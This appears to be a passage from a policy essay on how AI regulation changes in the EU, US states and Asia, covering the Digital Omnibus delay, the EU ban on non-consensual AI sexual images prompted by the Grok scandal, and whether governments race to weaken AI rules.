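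Company lobbying is easier to see in the details of the final text than in the delay. Pinsent Masons notes that industry had long complained about having to comply with both the AI Act and product safety law, and the final text reduces that overlap. Many of the companies that benefit make lifts, machines and medical devices in Europe. The Greens/EFA group in Parliament saw the Commission's proposal as deregulation under the pretext of cutting red tape.

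American trade threats are the hardest cause to assess. Fortune (2025) reported in March that European lawmakers feared the Commission would weaken parts of the AI rules because of American lobbying and pressure from the Trump administration. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November, days after the Commission had proposed the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

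The contents of the Omnibus don't fit well with the idea that American threats drove it, though the timing is suggestive. American officials complained most about the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content online, and the Omnibus eased neither. It also kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, and gave the Commission more power over AI built into the largest online platforms. One would expect a package driven by American threats to have relaxed those rules. The threats may still have made European politicians more receptive to a delay they already wanted.

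None of these causes involves a product that was unavailable in Europe. The high-risk duties had not started to apply, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model by May 2026. Foreign products add to the fear of falling behind, but that fear is mostly that Europe makes too little AI of its own. Postponing a market-access rule is a poorly targeted remedy, because an American seller of hiring software gets the same 16 extra months as a German one.

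### What happened to the plan to ease the GDPR

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR at the same time, in a separate bill that was still not law in early December 2026. This bill is more closely connected to a product that Europe lacked, because doubts about training on personal data had kept Meta's chatbot out.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the law would no longer cover some pseudonymised data (such as data with names replaced by codes). It also wanted to state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train AI. On October 21, 2026, the Council adopted its position, which keeps the existing definition but accepts legitimate interest as a basis for both developing and running AI, in a new article (KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). People could still object to this use of their data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training,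 weniger Datenschutz*, considers the legal basis shaky and expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions have to negotiate.

The change would come too late to help Meta, which began its training six months before the Commission proposed it. It would mostly confirm what regulators had already accepted in principle. Regulators could still dispute whether a company's safeguards were good enough, so some of the doubt that delayed Meta would remain.

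### Grok and the ban on sexual images

In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok, which is built into X, a new image-editing feature. Users quickly began altering photographs of real women and girls to make them look naked or sexualised. The French nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images on January 5 and 6, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

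The Commission called the images "clearly illegal" and opened an investigation of X under the DSA, but on March 11 it confirmed that no EU law, including the AI Act, banned AI systems capable of producing them. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) point out that laws such as the DSA mainly deal with how such material spreads on platforms, and supported a ban on creating it as well.

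The order of events strongly suggests that Grok caused the change:

- **November 2025:** The Commission proposed the Omnibus without any such ban (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).
- **January 2026:** After the images spread, MEPs called for a ban, and the Commission began to consider one (Werner, 2026, in *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*).
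- **March 2026:** The Council added a ban to its position at the last minute. Parliament's negotiators agreed on one the next day, and two committees backed it on March 18 by 101 votes to 9, in a vote on the whole package (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*).
- **May 7, 2026:** The ban became part of the final deal, "in the wake of the Grok scandal", in the words of Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.
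- **December 2, 2026:** The ban began to apply.

The wording of the ban also suggests that Grok influenced it. A rule written only for "nudification" apps could have covered just the systems designed to undress people, leaving out general chatbots like Grok. The final text also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if its provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A company that sells a general photo editor is therefore responsible if users can easily undress a colleague with it. The ban is limited to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, and a separate provision covers sexual images of children. Users break the rule only if they use an AI system to make the banned images.

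The ban got into the law through pressure from national governments. France and Spain championed it, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole Omnibus package unless it included the ban. Companies wanted the Omnibus passed before August 2, so supporters of the ban could use the deadline as leverage.

Before the law changed, regulators had pressured xAI into restricting the Grok feature to paying subscribers and then blocking it wherever such images were illegal. AI Forensics still found ways around the restrictions. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok entirely. Some of the improvement in Europe therefore came from existing law and bad publicity, before anyone could enforce the new ban.

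### Why some changes tightened the law and others loosened it

ChatGPT and Grok were foreign products, but both were available in Europe, and some of the people harmed by Grok's images lived there. When a product is already in use at home, lawmakers don't have to loosen a rule to get it, and its harms are much easier to see. A product that stays abroad creates pressure to loosen the rules, because people notice the benefits they are missing more than the harms they have avoided.

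The direction of change also depended on who in Europe would bear the burden of a stricter rule. The ban on sexual images had identifiable victims and put little burden on ordinary European companies, so it gained support from left and right. The duties first proposed for general-purpose models would have fallen almost entirely on American companies. Once France and Germany had developers of their own, their governments argued for lighter duties. The high-risk duties would have burdened thousands of European companies, while the people those duties protect, such as job applicants whom an algorithm might reject unfairly, mostly don't know they need protection.

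It also helped that lawmakers already had a bill to amend. The AI Act was still under negotiation when ChatGPT arrived, and the Omnibus was open when Grok's images spread. Senator Kefauver's drug bill was similarly pending when Americans learned about thalidomide. If the Grok scandal had come in September 2026, lawmakers would have needed a new proposal or another bill to attach the ban to. Instead, they reached a political agreement four months after the images spread, which is very fast for the EU.

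A foreign launch can tighten domestic law or help loosen it, but the evidence for tightening is stronger. The launches of ChatGPT and Grok each preceded a specific provision that earlier drafts lacked. No comparable launch preceded the delay of the duties for high-risk systems, which resulted from late standards and a general fear of becoming less competitive.

### What would count against an effect of the product

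The claim about ChatGPT would be weaker if Parliament's negotiators had drafted duties for models before November 2022, or if Parliament had merely adopted the Council's rules. Tudorache's remark in February 2023 makes it unlikely that the lead negotiators had such a draft, though individual MEPs may have planned one. Parliament's text also differed from the Council's in what it regulated and in whether the law itself defined the duties.

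For the Omnibus, the missing evidence is the kind that would support a product effect, such as minutes or letters showing that governments wanted to delay the high-risk rules because a particular product was unavailable. A pattern of lawmakers relaxing the rules that companies had blamed for late launches would also support it. However, Apple blamed the DMA and Meta's delay came from the GDPR, and the part of the package that became law in 2026 left both laws largely unchanged.

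The claim about Grok is easier to challenge, because apps that undress people in photographs had existed since at least 2019 and campaigners already wanted to ban them. The Commission also had to review the Act's list of prohibited practices, and might have proposed a ban then. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal began, Britain's government announced a plan to outlaw such apps. European lawmakers might therefore have passed a ban within a few years even without the scandal. Grok probably brought the ban forward, and is the most likely reason it covers general chatbots as well as apps designed to undress people.

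## Whether governments compete to have the weakest AI rules

The EU used the Digital Omnibus to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because it feared falling behind the United States and China. If other governments react the same way, they could enter a race to the bottom and all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. American states are a good place to look for such a race, because a company can move between them without changing its currency, its language or most of its customers.

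### What a race requires

The argument has four premises:

- Companies can move the activity that the rule covers.
- They do move for lighter rules, instead of choosing a place for its engineers, customers or electricity.
- Governments value the business they would gain or keep above the protection they would give up.
- Each government expects the others to cut.

Suppose (all figures are invented) that countries A and B each gain 10 billion euros a year from AI businesses, and each has strict safety rules that save its residents 4 billion a year in harm. If the rules cover only activity inside the country and one country alone relaxes them, businesses worth 6 billion a year move there from the other. If the rules cover everyone who sells in the country, no business gains by moving. The table gives each country's total in billions, with A's first.

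| Choice | Location rule | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 14 and 14 | 14 and 14 |
| A relaxes, B stays strict | 16 and 8 | 10 and 14 |
| A stays strict, B relaxes | 8 and 16 | 14 and 10 |
| Both relax | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

Under a location rule, A does better by relaxing its rules, whatever B does (16 instead of 14 if B stays strict, and 10 instead of 8 if B relaxes). The same is true of B, so both relax and get 10, although each would have got 14 if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only if the business that moves is worth more than the protection. If the protection were worth 7 billion, a country that relaxed alone would gain 6 billion in business and lose 7 billion in protection, so neither would relax.

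In this version, each government does better by relaxing its rules, whatever it expects the other to do. Expectations do matter if some of the business is lost in the move. Suppose the relaxing country gains only 3 of the 6 billion that the strict one loses. Relaxing alone then brings 13, less than the 14 from both staying strict, but a country that expects its neighbour to relax would still rather relax and get 10 than stay strict and get 8. A rumour that a rival is about to deregulate could therefore lead both governments to relax, even though each would prefer that both stay strict.

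Under a market-access rule, a country that relaxes its rules gives up 4 billion of protection and attracts no companies. A strict country may miss some products, as Europe has. If that costs its residents 1 billion a year, strict rules still leave it with 13 billion, compared with 10 billion if it relaxes. If the loss is 5 billion, the country is better off relaxing whatever the other country does. In that case it isn't competing with the other country and may be correcting a bad rule.

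Most of the disputed AI rules are market-access rules, which is a strong theoretical reason to doubt that governments are competing to have the weakest ones. But politicians can still fear that companies will leave, even when leaving wouldn't exempt those companies from the rules.

### Token sales after an American warning

Start-ups that sell cryptocurrency tokens can move between countries almost for free. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling new digital tokens over the internet, so it needs little more than a website and a registered company. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, concluded that the tokens of a project called the DAO were securities. Its reasoning could apply to many other tokens, so selling them from the United States became riskier. Switzerland's regulator offered issuers early guidance, while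 Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein passed laws meant to attract them.

In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) counted token sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. Sales in Europe rose from 2.6 a month before the report to 18.7 afterwards, while the average for the other seven regions rose from 0.5 to 2.7. Europe's increase was larger by about 14 sales a month, or by about 6 if the main European hubs (Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar) are excluded.

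The figure of 14 exaggerates the shift, because token sales were growing rapidly everywhere and Europe started with more of them. Sales grew 7.2-fold in Europe and 5.4-fold elsewhere. If Europe had grown only as fast as the rest of the world, it would have had about 14 sales a month instead of 18.7, so its faster growth accounts for between four and five sales a month. Europe's share of all sales rose from 43% to 50%.

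North America didn't visibly lose business either. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their calculation as if North America were the region that had gained, they found a small increase of about 1.3 sales a month. Sales there might have grown faster without the warning, but a large migration from the United States to Europe should have produced a fall. The study locates projects mainly by where their companies are registered, so some of the movement may have been only on paper. Sharma and colleagues warn against strong causal claims.

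So even in an industry where companies have almost nothing to move, the measured shift was moderate. The countries that gained also did not always have the fewest rules. Switzerland appealed to companies partly because they could find out which rules applied to them.

### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California considered SB 1047, the strictest American AI bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and placed duties on the data centres used to train them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges in its comparison of AI laws, *Toward a Federal Framework*, that the bill went much further than the EU's AI Act on these models.

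In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI said the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help them, because the bill covered companies doing business in the state wherever they were based, which is the situation in the market-access column of the table. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored small models that might be just as dangerous, but he also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fear of losing them may have contributed to the veto.

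Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess their models for such risks and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved its own version in 2026. The details below come from CSIS.

| Bill | Outcome | Ability to shut a model down | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents | Whistleblower protection |
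|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Required | Required | 72 hours | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Signed, 2025 | Not required | Optional | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, 2025 | Not required | Optional | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved, 2026 | Not required | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Yes |

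The state laws do not fit the pattern of a race to the bottom, in which each state would offer companies lighter rules than the last. New York dropped whistleblower protection but set a shorter deadline for reporting most incidents. Illinois then required outside evaluation, which California and New York had both removed from their bills after opposition. A state that wanted to attract developers could also have chosen not to pass a law.

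Companies weakened these laws mostly by lobbying inside each state. CSIS found that the toughest bills failed and that the ones that passed resemble what the industry was already doing. Companies therefore also have little reason to move to avoid them. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, by developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Writing a safety plan costs such a developer very little compared with training the model, and New York would require one anyway.

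None of California's most prominent AI developers is known to have left because of SB 53. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, but he blamed a California law about schools and students' gender identity. He also supported SB 1047.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado fits the race-to-the-bottom story better, because it weakened an AI law before the law took effect. The 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in hiring, housing, lending and similar decisions did not discriminate. It was due to start in February 2026, but after talks on revising it collapsed in August 2025, lawmakers postponed it to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

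On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI bias law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the old law's bias audit requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). A company that turns someone down with the help of AI must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

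Many technology companies had argued that the old law would make firms avoid Colorado, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, had warned that 30,000 technology jobs could be lost, Denver7 reported. In February 2026, the data-analysis company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

Palantir's move from Colorado to the Miami area is the closest example of a company leaving over an AI law, but the evidence is weak. The company gave no official reason. Its annual reports had mentioned Colorado's law and warned that complying with such obligations might be "difficult, onerous, and costly", according to a Gazette column, *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026). The Real Deal (2026) points to other possible motives, including protests in Denver over Palantir's work on deportations and the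 Miami offices of its chairman, Peter Thiel. The new headquarters was at first a co-working space north of Miami, according to a regulatory filing cited in Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

Moving also wouldn't have freed Palantir from the law as long as it did business in Colorado. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers companies "doing business in Colorado", as did the 2024 act. A company can reduce its exposure by no longer hiring there, but a Florida headquarters doesn't exempt the software it sells to a Denver bank.

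The timing doesn't suggest that Palantir's move caused the rewrite either. Polis had spent two years asking lawmakers to revise the law, and the group that drafted the compromise began work in late 2025, before Palantir moved. It included labour organisations as well as technology companies, according to ArcaMax. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6.

Washington put more direct pressure on Colorado than Florida did. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the old law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, four days before lawmakers introduced the replacement (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). The order came late in the drafting, so it probably made a deal more urgent without determining the bill's contents.

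Polis had also supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules, according to the privacy group EPIC. A governor in a prisoner's dilemma would want a common minimum standard, so that other states couldn't undercut Colorado. Polis instead backed a limit on how strict states could be, which suggests he thought the drawbacks of strict rules outweighed the protection they offered. Colorado may therefore have relaxed its law because its governor disliked it from the start, rather than to compete with other states.

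### Federal attempts to stop the states

If states were already competing to have the weakest rules, the federal government would have little reason to stop them from regulating. Since 2025 it has tried repeatedly:

- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Office of Senator Markey (2025) cited the vote that November while opposing an attempt to put a similar provision into a defence bill, which also failed.
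- **December 2025:** President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Colorado case was the task force's first visible action, according to LexBlog.
- **March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws.
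- **July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this.

None of these had produced a federal statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can direct federal lawyers and money, but it can't repeal a state's law. The states kept their powers, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant makes strict rules more expensive for them. In the payoff table, Washington was lowering the value of staying strict, whatever the neighbouring states did.

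Republican states have also wanted AI rules. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the administration putting political pressure on its allies in states such as Florida and Utah. The administration would not have needed to pressure these states if they had been eager to undercut California with weaker rules.

The leading House bill on AI at the end of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan support. It would require the largest developers to have independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. On November 19 Trahan instead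 proposed "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones.

A floor would solve the prisoner's dilemma by stopping states from undercutting each other, and it would still let them set stricter rules. A ceiling would prevent them from doing so. With Democrats taking control of both chambers in January 2027, as Smith notes, a floor became more likely, but the bill had not passed and any law would probably need Trump's signature.

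### What drew AI companies to smaller markets

South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all want AI investment. Their markets are small enough for companies to skip, so they should be more tempted than the EU or California to compete by offering light rules. All four have lighter rules than the EU, but the investments they attracted seem to have had causes other than those rules.

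South Korea passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, the opposite of what we would expect if governments were competing to have the weakest rules. Since January 2026, the law has required companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. It covers foreign services with Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. The burden is light, though, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) and a government promise not to impose fines for at least a year.

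The big announcements came after parliament had passed this law and before it took effect. In October 2025 OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK on memory chips and Korean data centres, Amazon promised another $5 billion, and Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors. The companies knew the rules were coming, but Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the advanced memory that AI processors need, which is much harder to find elsewhere than light rules.

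Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no fines, but it can't have attracted the investments people often mention alongside it. In April 2024, more than a year before parliament passed the act, Microsoft announced an investment of $2.9 billion and Oracle one of $8 billion. OpenAI opened its Tokyo office that same April and gave local businesses early access to a version of GPT-4 adapted to Japanese. The investors could have expected a light law, but Japan is also one of the world's largest economies, and its companies wanted computing capacity nearby.

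An older rule, Japan's copyright exception, is more likely to attract AI work. Since 2019 it has allowed companies to train AI on protected works without permission in most cases. The exception covers copying done in Japan, so a developer could in principle gain by training there. Singapore has had a similar exception since 2021. Yet the leading developers train mostly in the United States, where the data centres are, even though copyright law there has been less certain. Light rules also haven't made people in Japan early users of AI. In a survey for Japan's communications ministry in the 2024 fiscal year, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with about 59% in Germany.

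Singapore has no general AI law. It publishes voluntary guidelines and offers companies a free testing toolkit, AI Verify. In 2024 Amazon announced a further 12 billion Singapore dollars of investment there, and OpenAI said it would open an office. But Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and power, and has limited them since it resumed approvals in 2022. Despite Singapore's light AI rules, the shortage of electricity led data centre developers to build across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

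The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and has courted AI companies ever since. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in April 2024, and in May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The country has no general AI law, but it also has cheap energy, quick permits and state funds that invest billions in AI companies. G42 had to distance itself from Chinese suppliers to get American partners, and the data centre depends on American processors, which need export licences from Washington. American export controls, rather than Emirati AI law, therefore determined whether the data centre could go ahead.

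A data centre in Abu Dhabi can serve customers in other countries, so its location doesn't determine which products people in Abu Dhabi can use. Governments compete over where data centres are built, as they do with car factories. They can offer land, power and tax breaks without weakening any rule that protects users.

### Lenient test schemes within the EU

EU countries can't weaken the AI Act on their own, but they can compete in how they apply it. The Act requires each country to have a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage" if national authorities interpret the Act differently.

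Suppose a company in Vienna has built software that ranks job applicants and doesn't know how much testing for bias the Act requires. One country's authority tells companies to test for sex and age, and another also requires tests for ethnicity and disability. The company applies to the first authority and later receives a report on what it did there. Authorities elsewhere in the EU are supposed to take that report into account in the company's favour, so the easier interpretation could spread to countries that never chose it.

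Governments have a motive to accommodate companies, because an early and popular sandbox can make a country look like a good place to start an AI business. Ahern cites research that found more venture investment in financial technology where regulators had opened sandboxes. The sandboxes may not have caused that investment, because countries with growing financial technology industries may be more likely to open them.

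The benefit of choosing a lenient sandbox is limited, however. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is protected from fines during the tests, but the authority can't waive the Act's requirements. Completing the tests doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies, whereas following the EU's official technical standards does. Companies may also worry about showing unfinished products to the authority that will later supervise them. Ahern therefore sees a risk that sandboxes will attract too few companies. If so, governments are unlikely to compete to offer the most lenient one. To address diverging interpretations, Ahern proposes common guidance from the European Commission and the board of national AI authorities, which would remove the advantage of seeking out a lenient authority.

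### The race between the United States and China

OpenAI gave a different warning in a March 2025 submission to the White House. It argued that China could benefit from regulatory arbitrage created by American states, because state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Abiri quotes OpenAI's description of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

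OpenAI was concerned that a market-access rule would in practice bind only some of the companies it covers, not that American companies would move to China. This concern has some merit, since a state can hardly fine a developer that has no American office and publishes its model for anyone to download. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only a few very large developers and mostly require documents, such as safety plans, which seem unlikely to slow those developers enough for a Chinese rival to catch up. OpenAI also had an interest in having fewer state laws to follow.

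Abiri replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that weakening safety rules to win such a race fails even on national security grounds. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards to gain a few months takes on lasting risks for a temporary lead. If its rival does the same, both are less safe and neither is ahead, as in the bottom row of the payoff table.

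The argument about leads is persuasive for ordinary commercial models, but it won't persuade a government that expects a lead of a few months to be decisive in cyberwarfare. Abiri's further claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is much weaker. American investors backed fewer European start-ups after the GDPR, and Abiri's comparison with environmental rules for cars concerns a very different industry.

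China and the United States have also not simply competed to have fewer rules. China kept its approval requirement and added regulations. The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation, but after Anthropic showed in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked about releasing such models only once they had "been proven safe". According to CSIS, the US government's AI testing centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements are voluntary, but they show that rivalry over security can also lead a government to want more control over its own companies.

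### Whether EU rules spread instead

The Brussels effect would make rules stricter instead. In Bradford's account, it needs a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't move away, and a product that is costly to split into versions. For most AI products, the EU meets the conditions on market size, strictness and customers. Its regulators' capacity is less certain, given the late standards and missing national authorities that led to the Omnibus.

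Companies can easily withhold a feature from one market, as Apple did with Siri AI. But a developer trains a large model only once, at great expense, so it has good reason to use the same safety tests and documents worldwide. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules on models than for rules on features.

The evidence on models is hard to interpret. Company safety policies match much of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Oxford research that CSIS cites. But many of these policies are older than the code, and its drafters consulted the companies, so the policies could have influenced the code instead. CSIS doubts that EU rules inspired the similar American laws. Those laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, before the EU had agreed on the AI Act. Some experts were also involved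 in both American and EU efforts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's code.

The American laws also cover much less than the EU's. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about eighteen above the EU's. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely reveal how much computing power they used. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out.

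Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to be most likely among large American companies that sell high-risk systems. Nobody can test that until the AI Act's duties for those systems apply in December 2027. So far, the governments that borrowed the Act's high-risk category have weakened or dropped it. Colorado used the category in its 2024 act but dropped it from the replacement, and South Korea adopted a similar one with very small fines.

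### What governments learn from one another

Competition between governments can also improve rules, because each can see what the others tried. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act covered small models made by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger model. Lawmakers probably had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind. But the draft would not have covered an equally dangerous small model made by another method, and the final act dropped the provision and adopted California's definition. CSIS sees such changes as a reason for Congress to let states test AI rules instead of overriding them.

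So far, the states have learned more from each other's drafts and from companies' objections than from results. SB 1047's failure shows that the industry disliked a shutdown requirement, but because the bill never took effect, it isn't evidence that the requirement would have worked badly. Colorado repealed its first law before anyone could tell whether bias audits reduced discrimination. Illinois may provide better evidence, because its law requires the outside evaluations that California and New York made optional. If evaluators there find dangers that companies' own tests missed, other states will have a reason to copy the requirement. Companies will have a stronger case against it if the evaluators find nothing after several years.
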